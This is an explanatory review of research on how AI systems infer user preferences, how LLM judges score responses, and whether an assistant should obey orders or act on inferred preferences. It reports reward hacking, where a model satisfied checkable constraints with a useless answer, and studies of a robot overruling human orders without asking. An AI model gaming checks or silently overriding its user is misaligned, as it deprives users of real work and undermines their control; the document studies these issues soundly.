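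Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on similar conversations. It reached 53%, ahead of GPT-5. A version that kept a short written memory of the user instead of rereading everything reached 55%. Some of this gain may come from the model getting used to the style of the data, since the same process generated the training and test questions. But together with the Bayesian teaching results, these results suggest that training a model to infer preferences can matter more than its size or general skill at following instructions.

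### Reasoning models and the newest systems

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the best of OpenAI's models were the ones that reason at length before answering, such as o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. Reasoning could help with inferring the preference, with applying it, or with both. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide a way to separate the two. They ask a model for a probability and, separately, for a decision, and then split the cost of a bad decision into two parts:

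total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the loss from choosing the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were right. The optimisation residual is the additional loss from the action the model took.

The flight customer in the earlier example has a 70% chance of being willing to pay 200 dollars extra for JetBlue. JetBlue costs 100 dollars more than Delta, so booking JetBlue is worth 40 dollars more on average than booking Delta.

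| Probability the assistant states | Flight it books | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Delta | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| 40% | Delta | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| 40% | JetBlue | $40 | −$40 | $0 |

The first two assistants make the same mistake for different reasons. More evidence about the customer would help only the second, because the first already has the right probability but doesn't act on it. The third books the right flight despite stating the wrong probability, which can happen when a model doesn't base its decision on the probability it states.

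Sun and colleagues tested this on artificial prediction problems with up to five yes-or-no features. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that caused regret (loss relative to the best choice) when allowed to reason. On harder problems, regret came mainly from wrong probability estimates. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often failed to act on its own stated probabilities, even in simple cases. When the researchers gave it the probabilities directly, it chose the matching action reliably with reasoning and between 87% and 90% of the time without.

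Although these problems don't involve anyone's preferences, they suggest that newer models that reason have less trouble than Gemma using what they are told. Inferring the right probabilities from limited evidence remains harder. The training experiments in the same study also match the Gemma results. Rewarding accurate probabilities did not necessarily lead to better decisions, and rewarding good decisions did not improve the probabilities. Rewarding both improved both, as long as the test used the same format as the training.

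The most recent evidence on preferences comes from *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected logs of daily activities such as meals, exercise and shopping from 42 participants over 28 to 44 days. Each participant also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences they might never state. The researchers asked 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict the answers.

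With the full log, the best model was right 55.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The logs improved accuracy far more than the participants' profiles did, so the models did learn from what people had done. Adding a profile and a deliberately vague summary of the participant's survey answers raised the best score to 73.2%, which means even the newest systems still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong.

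It is hard to say how much room for improvement this leaves. About half of the events in each log were synthetic, and the researchers designed many of these to hint at the participant's survey answers, so the models may have had more to go on than they would with an ordinary diary. On the other hand, a perfect score from the logs alone would be impossible if people's survey answers fit their behaviour as loosely as the flight participants' ratings fitted their choices. Qiu and colleagues could calculate how well an ideal assistant would do with their simulated users, but nobody can do that here.

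## Does training in instruction following make a model a better judge of responses?

A judge is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses, often to supply the reward for training other models. Judging is itself an instruction-following task, because the prompt gives the model a request, a response and a scoring rule to apply. Training that makes a model follow requests more accurately might therefore also make it apply scoring rules more accurately and detect when a response leaves out something the user asked for.

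Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave the first clear report of instruction following and judging improving together. Under their judge prompt, the model gives a response up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and writes a short justification before the score.

### A model that trains on its own scores

The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, a model without instruction tuning. In the first round, they trained it on 3,200 requests with good human responses and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had an instruction-tuned model score responses that people had already ranked, and kept the scores that agreed with the human ranking.

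In each later round, a separate model writes new requests. The model in training writes four responses to each one and scores every response three times with the judge prompt. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores become a training pair, unless the scores are tied. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises:

−log σ(β · [log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

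Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to request x, and π₀ is the same probability under a fixed reference copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred response y⁺ relative to the rejected one y⁻. The updated model then writes and scores the responses for the next round.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each version's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's, and how well each version's scores matched human rankings it was not trained on.

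| Version | Win rate | Pairs ranked as people did | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples only | – | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| Round 1 (adds judging examples) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| Round 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| Round 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 0.349 |

Adding the judging examples raised agreement the most, by 13.6 percentage points. This isn't evidence that skill at following instructions transfers to judging, because the researchers had taught the model to judge. The judging examples also didn't improve instruction following. In direct comparisons, the versions with and without them each won about 31% of the time.

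The evidence for transfer comes from rounds 2 and 3, which added no judging examples. Agreement rose by another 3.0 points, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had improved at following instructions in general. Rank correlation rose by 0.070 over these two rounds, compared with 0.026 from the judging examples.

A gain of 3.0 points is small for a test of this size. The human rankings cover 541 responses to about 190 requests, which make about 500 pairs, so each agreement figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The experiment also used only one model. That model trained on pairs selected using its own judgments, so it may have learned to tell good responses from bad ones directly. A cleaner test would train a model to follow instructions using data that no judge had scored, then measure how well it judges responses.

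The wording of the judge prompt affected agreement with people more than any of the training did. The first version in the table agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs, but on only 26.6% with a different five-point prompt that described each score as a level of quality.

The win rates should also be read with some caution, because the average response more than doubled in length between rounds 1 and 3, and judges tend to favour long responses. However, the researchers' own blind comparisons also favoured the later versions.

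### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to saturate, and later work found that it does. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the judge, which ordinary self-rewarding does not train after the start. Its method has the model compare pairs of its own judgments of the same response, then trains the model to prefer the better judgment. In a test with Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 34.9% to 35.5% between the third and fourth rounds with the ordinary method, but from 35.5% to 39.4% with judge training. Most of the evidence comes from the fourth round, since the two methods were less than a percentage point apart after the third.

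A perfect judge might not prevent the stall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that as a model improves, its worst response to a request becomes almost as good as its best. In their test, the gap between the two scores shrank ninefold. DPO learns from the difference between the responses, and the researchers prove a limit on how much it can learn:

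‖∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)‖ ≤ C · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The left side measures how strongly a pair changes the model's parameters. On the right, h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's internal representations of the two responses, and C is a constant for the pair. As the representations converge, the change approaches zero. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding, when the rejected responses came from the original model and the preferred ones from a version trained one step further.

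A model's scores for its own responses can also be misleading. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model's ranking of its own answers to school maths problems correlated at −0.2 with a stronger judge's ranking. In one DPO experiment, training on the stronger judge's scores improved accuracy by 7.7%, compared with 1.5% for training on the model's own scores.

### Do better writers make better judges?

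Other studies compare many models instead of following one through training. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by how often GPT-4o preferred their responses to a baseline's, and again by how often their verdicts on pairs of responses matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97 on difficult technical requests and 0.84 on more open-ended ones.

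These figures exclude the pairs on which GPT-4o gave a different verdict when the responses swapped places, which were more than half of all pairs. Including them lowers the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74. So the link between writing and judging is strongest where one response is clearly better, and personal taste matters least in those cases.

Both rankings also used GPT-4o as the standard, so a model similar to it would rank high in both. To check against human opinion, Liu, Liu and Cohan compared 23 models' skill as judges with their positions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The correlation was 0.86 when GPT-4o's verdicts were the standard and 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions that a program can check, correlated more strongly with the leaderboard (0.92).

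But a good IFEval score doesn't guarantee good judging. Llama 3 8B scored 77.1 on IFEval, higher than the much larger Qwen 1.5 72B, which scored 61.8. As a judge, however, Llama agreed with GPT-4o far less than Qwen did, scoring 6.4 to Qwen's 51.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found similar correlations on tasks with right answers, of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for code. These correlations don't show that training one skill improves the other, because larger models with better training data tend to do well at both.

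A more demanding test is whether a model judges a particular question better when it can answer that question itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven models mark answers written by weaker ones. The judges were too ready to mark answers as correct, so they looked accurate whenever the answer happened to be right. The researchers removed this effect with a partial correlation:

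r(G, J | A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) · r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²) · (1 − r(J, A)²))

G is 1 if the judge answers the question correctly itself, J is 1 if its verdict is correct, and A is 1 if the answer it is marking is correct. The correlation calculated from these variables was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and task, and never above 0.5. Some of these figures are unreliable, because most tasks had only 100 questions and strong models made almost no mistakes on the easiest tasks. But on the largest task, with 1,400 questions, all eleven correlations were below 0.3.

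When the researchers put the judge's own answer in the prompt as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. Part of that rise is automatic, because a verdict that relies on the judge's own answer tends to be right when that answer is right. But on the largest task, the reference also made verdicts more accurate for models that could answer more than half of the questions. When judging without the reference, those models did not use helpful information they had, much as Gemma did not use its own ratings of the user's preferences when recommending flights.

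### How well judges detect broken instructions

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell how well a response follows its instructions. The benchmark has 842 requests, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses. People checked most of the constraints, and programs checked the rest.

The benchmark counts one response as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint the other satisfies and at least one more. Suppose a user asks for an itinerary that is under 100 words, lists prices and has a formal tone. A response that does all three beats one that leaves out the prices. But if one response leaves out the prices and another is too casual, the benchmark records no preference, because the better response would depend on whether the user cares more about prices or tone.

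The best of 22 judges, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a rank correlation of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. If ties are ignored, that corresponds to ordering about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with about 88% for people. GPT-5.1 scored 0.525, and none of the specialised reward models scored above 0.2. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

The judges' main weakness was missing violations. Wen and colleagues measured this with F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.91 on satisfied constraints but only 0.68 on violated ones, and Qwen 2.5 72B, an instruction-tuned model, scored 0.84 and 0.25. About three quarters of the constraints were satisfied, so a judge that approved everything would still score about 0.85 on satisfied constraints and 0 on violated ones.

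Judges also did worse on style and role-playing constraints than on objective ones, and their performance fell as the responses improved. Both results matter for reward inference because a good assistant's responses will mostly differ in subtle ways.

### Turning a request into a checklist

Splitting a judgment into smaller questions can make judging easier. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge's standards shift with the pair of answers it sees, and that having it write down its criteria first substantially reduces this shift.

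*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses such criteria as a training reward, in a method called RLCF. Several small models first write responses of varying quality to a request. A larger model then lists the ways a response could fail, as yes-or-no questions, and gives each question an importance from 0 to 100. To score a response, the judge rates it on every question 25 times, and the method averages the ratings. If a program can check the answer, its result counts for half of that question's score. The reward is a weighted average:

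r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the response's score on question i, and wᵢ is that question's weight, or importance. Suppose a user asks for three flights under 300 dollars, in a friendly tone. A response might score 100 for listing three flights (weight 100), 50 for keeping to the price limit (weight 100) and 80 for its tone (weight 50). Its reward is (10,000 + 5,000 + 4,000) / 250, or 76.

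This is a linear reward function like the flight customer's, but a language model produces both the features and the weights from a single request. The weights are its guess about what matters to anyone who makes that request, and it writes a new checklist for each request.

The researchers used checklists for 130,000 real requests to train Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO. The table compares this model with one trained on the same judge's scores without a checklist and one trained using Skywork, a specialised reward model. The first three tests measure how well a model satisfies constraints, and the last two measure general helpfulness.

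| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Checklists improved all five scores, while the same judge without them improved none. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of gibberish. With a checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the gibberish 0.

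That judge was Qwen 2.5 72B, the model that detected so few violations in *IF-RewardBench*. It may still have supplied a useful reward because the method averages many ratings and trains only on the 40% of response pairs that differ most on some question, so the judge mostly had to decide clear cases.

Skywork, by contrast, is very good at predicting which response people prefer. It scored 89.9 on the hard chat questions in RewardBench, compared with 80.7 for checklists. Training on its scores still made the model worse on FollowBench, but much better on AlpacaEval. A reward can match human preferences more often and still be less useful for teaching a model to follow detailed instructions.

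A model's ability to follow instructions can also help produce a judge indirectly, by supplying training data. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer a request with and without an added constraint, such as a formal style. It labels the first response as satisfying the constraint and the second as violating it, then trains a small classifier on these labels. Some labels will be wrong, since a response can be formal without being asked to be, but the labels agreed closely with human annotations. Training Qwen 2.5 7B with the classifier's scores as a reward, together with program checks, raised its IFEval score from 73.9 to 78.9, compared with 75.2 for self-rewarding.

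### Satisfying the constraints without answering the request

A model can also score well on instruction following by doing what a program checks and little else. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When the model was given only a question, it wrote an explanation that judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also said to include exactly five numbers, it wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but which judges rated 2.00.

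Among the leading models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to answer the underlying request less well. Across five versions of small models, training on the program's verdicts raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered the average quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. On prompts where a model had failed the check before training and passed it afterward, the quality rating fell by about two points.

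Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x with constraints c, the probability of a good response y satisfies:

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) + constant

The first term on the right is about whether the response meets the constraints, which is all the program checks. The second is about whether the response is a plausible answer to the request. Simply adding the second term to the reward also failed, because the model learned to repeat predictable phrases.

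The proposed solution, CALIF, adds a small bonus only when the second term falls within a normal range. The range runs from the likelihood of the original model's answer with the constraints to that of its answer without them. Responses above the range get no reward at all. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.6, so the loss of quality was avoidable, though the gain in constraint satisfaction was smaller. Language models rated the quality, but an answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is clearly poor.

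Checklists have a milder version of this problem. In early experiments with RLCF, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this by adding to every checklist a question about whether the response directly addresses the request.

Training on instructions can also reduce reasoning ability, which a judge needs to check maths or a long argument. Ren and colleagues report lower scores on some general benchmarks after their training, even though they had mixed in maths and science problems to prevent this. Their explanation is that instruction following and reasoning are distinct abilities. Between rounds 1 and 3, Yuan and colleagues' model also got slightly worse at school maths (60.3% to 57.7%) and science questions (57.5% to 53.1%).

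A higher instruction-following score may therefore not mean that a model understands requests better. In the flight game, removing the listener's errors improved reward inference, but those were errors about which flight a customer meant. A program that counts numbers or commas doesn't test for such errors.

### Agreement with typical raters

A high score as a judge shows only that a model agrees with typical raters. Yuan and colleagues compared their model with rankings from the volunteers behind a public dataset, and Liu, Liu and Cohan used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. In *IF-RewardBench*, two annotators checked each preference, and Wen and colleagues kept only the 71.2% that both accepted. Filtering this way is sensible for measuring whether a response follows its instructions, but it removes many of the cases where reasonable people would disagree.

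Suppose a customer is loyal to JetBlue, and a $300 JetBlue flight and a $200 Delta flight both satisfy their request. A judge trained to match typical raters would probably choose Delta because it is cheaper, which would be wrong for this customer. To choose correctly, the judge would need to have learned about the customer from earlier requests, but most of the instruction-tuned models that Qiu and colleagues tested improved little after seeing a user's first choice.

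## Should a system follow the instruction or act on the preference it has inferred?

An assistant that has learned a customer's preferences will sometimes receive an instruction that goes against them. The customer may have made a mistake, or the assistant may have misjudged what the customer prefers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if people sometimes give mistaken orders, a system that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. The proof assumes that the system models the person correctly, and much of the case for obedience is that this model can be wrong.

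### A mistaken order

Suppose two flights differ only in price, and the customer asks for the $400 flight instead of the $300 one. The assistant considers two explanations. The customer may be a saver, with a weight of −1 per hundred dollars, who made a mistake, or a spender, with a weight of +1, who meant the request. With the rationality parameter β at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a saver a 27% chance of asking for the expensive flight and a spender a 73% chance.

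| Probability of a saver before the order | β | Probability of a saver after it | Better flight to book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27% | $400 |
| 90% | 1 | 77% | $300 |
| 90% | 5 | 6% | $400 |

An assistant that knows nothing about the customer should obey the order. One that has seen a history of cheap bookings should book the 300-dollar flight. That choice leaves a saver 100 dollars better off and a spender 100 dollars worse off, for an average gain of 54 dollars. In the last row the customer rarely makes mistakes, so the order is strong evidence that the assistant was wrong about them.

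Milli and colleagues study a general version of this problem. In each round a person orders an action, and a robot sees the order and decides what to do. Both want the same reward, a weighted sum of features, but only the person knows the weights. The researchers measure what the robot gains by not simply obeying:

Δ = E[r(robot's action) − r(ordered action)]

The best robot averages the reward weights over its posterior and takes the action with the highest reward under that average. Its Δ, the expected reward it gains over a robot that always obeys, is never negative, because it can always obey and it departs from an order only when another action has a higher expected reward. It obeys every order only if the person always orders the best action. With a less reliable person, the robot eventually gains more, but it takes longer to learn because the orders are noisier evidence.

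These gains are averages over all the people the robot might be serving. In the second row of the table, about one customer in four is a spender who would get a flight they didn't want.

The model also leaves out the customer's annoyance at ordering one flight and getting another, because the reward depends only on the action taken. Nor does it include the option of asking, which a real assistant may have. By the value-of-information calculation used earlier for flight bookings, asking the customer in the second row's case would be worth about 23 dollars, so an assistant that can easily check has little reason to overrule the customer silently.

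Milli and colleagues tested their results only in simulation, with ten possible actions, ten features and randomly drawn weights. The robot that inferred preferences achieved higher reward than an obedient one, and its obedience fell over time until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The simulated people's mistakes exactly matched the robot's model of human error, but real people's mistakes will not.

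### Orders that fit more than one preference

Even orders without mistakes can fit more than one set of weights, as with the loyal and lavish customers. The next table compares a patient customer, whose weights are −1 per hundred dollars and −0.5 per stop, with an impatient one, whose weights are −1 and −2.

| List | Flight | Patient | Impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nonstop, $250 | **−2.5** | **−2.5** |
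| First | One stop, $240 | −2.9 | −4.4 |
| First | Two stops, $220 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| Second | Nonstop, $300 | −3.0 | **−3.0** |
| Second | One stop, $200 | **−2.5** | −4.0 |
| Second | Two stops, $180 | −2.8 | −5.8 |

Both customers order the nonstop flight from the first list, but they want different flights from the second.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the customer keeps giving orders and makes no mistakes. In Milli and colleagues' proof, every set of weights that could explain all the orders so far, including the latest, makes the latest order the best choice, so the robot can obey without knowing which set is right. The ambiguity matters once the customer stops giving orders and the assistant has to book from the second list alone. It also matters if the customer makes mistakes, because the assistant then needs to know how bad an apparent mistake would be.

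The assistant can keep both possibilities open and choose the flight that is better on average. If the two customers are equally likely, the average weight per stop is −1.25, and the nonstop flight is better because it is worth −3 and the one-stop flight −3.25. If the customer is patient with 80% probability, the average weight is −0.8, and the one-stop flight is better because its value rises to −2.8. A more cautious assistant would compare the worst cases instead. It would book the nonstop flight in both situations, since that flight is worth −3 to either customer, while the one-stop flight could be worth −4.

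Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this kind of caution to reward functions that people write by hand, in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their method treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environments the designer had in mind. If θ̃ is the written function and θ the true one, then:

P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β · true reward of the behaviour that θ̃ produces in those environments)

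This is the Boltzmann formula again, with reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over θ, and the robot plans for the worst of the plausible reward functions.

The same reasoning applies to a spoken rule. Suppose a customer looks at a list of nonstop flights and says "always book the cheapest". The rule works equally well on that list whether or not the customer minds stops, so the assistant can't tell from it whether they do. If a later list includes a three-stop flight that is 20 dollars cheaper, an assistant that treats the rule as the whole reward function will book it, but one that considers that the customer was choosing among nonstop flights will remain unsure about stops and, if it is cautious, avoid them.

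In the original simulations, the designer's maps contained no lava, but the robot later had to cross maps with lava. The written reward function did not penalize crossing lava, but the cautious robot usually went around it anyway. However, a system that plans for the worst case also tends to avoid unfamiliar options that would have been good, such as a new airline with better service.

More evidence reduces the need for caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then combines them by treating each one as an observation. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), the system asks the designer to choose between reward functions, and it selects the questions whose answers would be most informative. This did substantially better than the original method in test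 environments. The system can also ask the designer to compare two imperfect behaviours, so the designer doesn't need to know what the best behaviour looks like.

### Preferences the features cannot express

Considering several possible sets of weights does not help if all of them leave out something the customer cares about. Suppose a customer keeps ordering a 400-dollar flight over a 300-dollar one because it lands nearer their home, but the assistant represents only price and carrier. At first the assistant may treat the orders as mistakes and book the cheaper flight. After enough orders, it may decide that the customer likes paying more and start booking expensive flights that land far from the customer's home.

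In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked relevant features obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes earned less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less damage. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still gained from inference and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore usually include it.

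The researchers also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. It uses a maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable, with a limit on their size. After a single order, a robot using this estimate will follow the order if any weights at all could make that action the best. So the robot obeys for the first B rounds, and for each round i checks whether weights fitted to that order alone would reproduce it:

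Õ = (1/B) · Σ 1[best action under the weights fitted to order i = order i]

If Õ is clearly below 1, the person is giving orders that no weighting of the known features could justify, and the robot goes back to obeying. A robot that checked for ten rounds got more reward than an unchecked one when features were missing, and did as well when none were missing.

This check needs many options relative to the number of features. An order fails it only if the other options' feature values surround those of the ordered option, so that no weights make it the best. For example, if three flights have feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weights make the middle flight the single best option. But if there are only three flights and they don't lie on a line, some weights make each one the best choice, so any order passes. The check would therefore detect almost nothing in Lin and colleagues'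 game, which has three flights and eight features.

An assistant could instead check how well its estimate predicts later orders. If the predictions were poor, the assistant would know something was wrong, but not whether the customer had made a mistake or its estimate had left out a feature. Those explanations call for opposite responses, so this is a good time to ask the customer.

### Misjudging whether someone is teaching

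An assistant can also have the right features and still misread how a person uses words or actions to communicate. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares people who simply do what they want with people who choose actions to teach a robot. In the mushroom game, inferring a guide's horizon was one way to handle a similar uncertainty.

In their example, a robot knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching, puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person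 is teaching, puts it at zero. If the person wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot may keep avoiding grass that they would have been happy for it to use.

Milli and Dragan prove that misreading someone as a teacher is never better than misreading a teacher as someone who isn't teaching. H₀ is a literal person, H₁ a teacher, R₀ a literal robot and R₁ a pedagogic one. With U as the payoff they share:

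U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot responds best to the person it expects. The middle step holds because the teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't teaching does.

Even with this ranking, the pedagogic robot can still be the better choice. Suppose it scores 10 with a teacher and 4 with anyone else, while the literal robot scores 8 and 7. The pedagogic robot gains 2 points with a teacher and loses 3 with anyone else, so it does better overall if more than 60% of people are teaching. In the mushroom game, for example, it was better to assume a long horizon than a short one.

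The researchers also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. The participants moved around a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or cost two points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points, while the others also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch them, so they had a reason to teach.

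As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with teachers. Even with teachers, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not significant. It had been more accurate in simulations, where teachers behaved exactly as modeled.

Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't do so consistently. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of the participants in the teaching condition better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the researchers did not identify. The experiment involved paths on a grid, and people may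 teach more consistently in words.

A natural remedy is to give the robot a more accurate model of people, but this did not help. A model that mixed teaching and literal behaviour predicted the participants' actions much better without improving the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a better predictor can even infer worse. In flight terms, suppose customers of type A make three remarks and customers of type B make six:

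| Remark | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| "Any JetBlue flight" | 2 | 0 |
| "Something decent" | 1 | 2 |
| "The cheapest one" | 0 | 4 |

One model of the customers matches these proportions exactly. Another wrongly predicts that type B will say "something decent" twice as often as "the cheapest one". The accurate model assigns the nine remarks four times the probability that the other does. But if both models start with equal probabilities for the types, the accurate one assigns a lower probability to the correct types (0.125, against 0.148 for the other).

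The inaccurate model does better because its error happens to cancel another one, the assumption of equal starting odds. Type B made twice as many of the remarks, so the odds should have been 2 to 1. With those odds, the accurate model scores 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. Improving one part of a model can therefore make its inferences worse while other parts are still wrong, so developers should test a model of the customer on the preferences it infers as well as on the remarks it predicts.

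### Telling a mistake from a preference

A system that overrules an instruction needs some way of knowing that the instruction was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can't show this. A customer would always book the most expensive flight if they liked expensive flights and chose well, if they disliked them and chose as badly as possible, or if they had no preference and followed a habit of doing so.

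The Boltzmann formula has this problem built in, because it depends only on the product of β and the reward:

exp(β · r) = exp((−β) · (−r))

A person with reward r who tends to choose well behaves exactly like a person with the opposite reward who tends to choose badly. Researchers rule out the second explanation by assuming that β is positive, but no amount of data from the same person could confirm that assumption.

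Some confusion between preferences and mistakes is harmless. If an assistant assumes that a customer is twice as careful as they really are, its maximum likelihood weights will be half as large, but the ranking of flights will stay the same. Milli and colleagues therefore see this estimate as safer in one respect than averaging over a posterior, which can lead to a different recommendation when β changes, as in the last two rows of the first table.

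Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system cannot find the most plausible explanation of a customer's behavior just by preferring simple ones, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. One is that the customer wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. A more sensible explanation is more complicated because it has to describe both the customer's preferences and their particular weaknesses, such as booking in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs further assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions are partly value judgments.

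Language can supply some of this information. A customer who says "I keep overpaying because I book too late" identifies both a preference and a weakness. The assistant must still assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want, even though Qiu and colleagues' participants often chose against their own ratings.

This is a mathematical argument, so experiments can't show how often the problem arises in practice. People still infer each other's preferences reasonably well, probably because they share many assumptions about how people make mistakes. The experiments with assigned preferences also avoid this problem, because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a good choice. The argument is strongest against a system that would overrule someone based only on their past behaviour, without asking them or giving them a way to object.

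### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers now publish documents that describe how their models should handle this choice. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and models should follow them within firm boundaries and under human oversight.

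OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not anticipate. But it also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but should not treat its prediction of what they would decide "as a decision the user has already made".

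For the customer who orders the 400-dollar flight, this means pointing out the cheaper one and then booking whichever they choose. Milli and colleagues' best robot would book the cheaper flight without consulting the customer. This is partly because the robot has no option to ask, and partly because the mathematical model treats an order only as evidence about the reward, whereas the Spec also values people making their own decisions, even bad ones.

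How much a model may infer also depends on the kind of preference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the version before the October revision, separates defaults that context can change from those that only an explicit instruction can change. A model may infer from the conversation that a user likes a casual tone, but it should not infer that they want it to be less truthful. For agents, the document also recommends avoiding irreversible actions and keeping side effects in proportion to the task. A flight assistant that is unsure what the user wants could follow this advice by booking a refundable ticket.

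Anthropic publishes a comparable document, a constitution, for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as an account of the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, and says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, attending to a person's underlying goals without assuming too much about what they really want. The two companies' positions on this question are close. Mowshowitz thinks the documents differ mainly in form, since the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action while the constitution emphasises character.

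Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI puts more weight on human control. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and must accept being shut down, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

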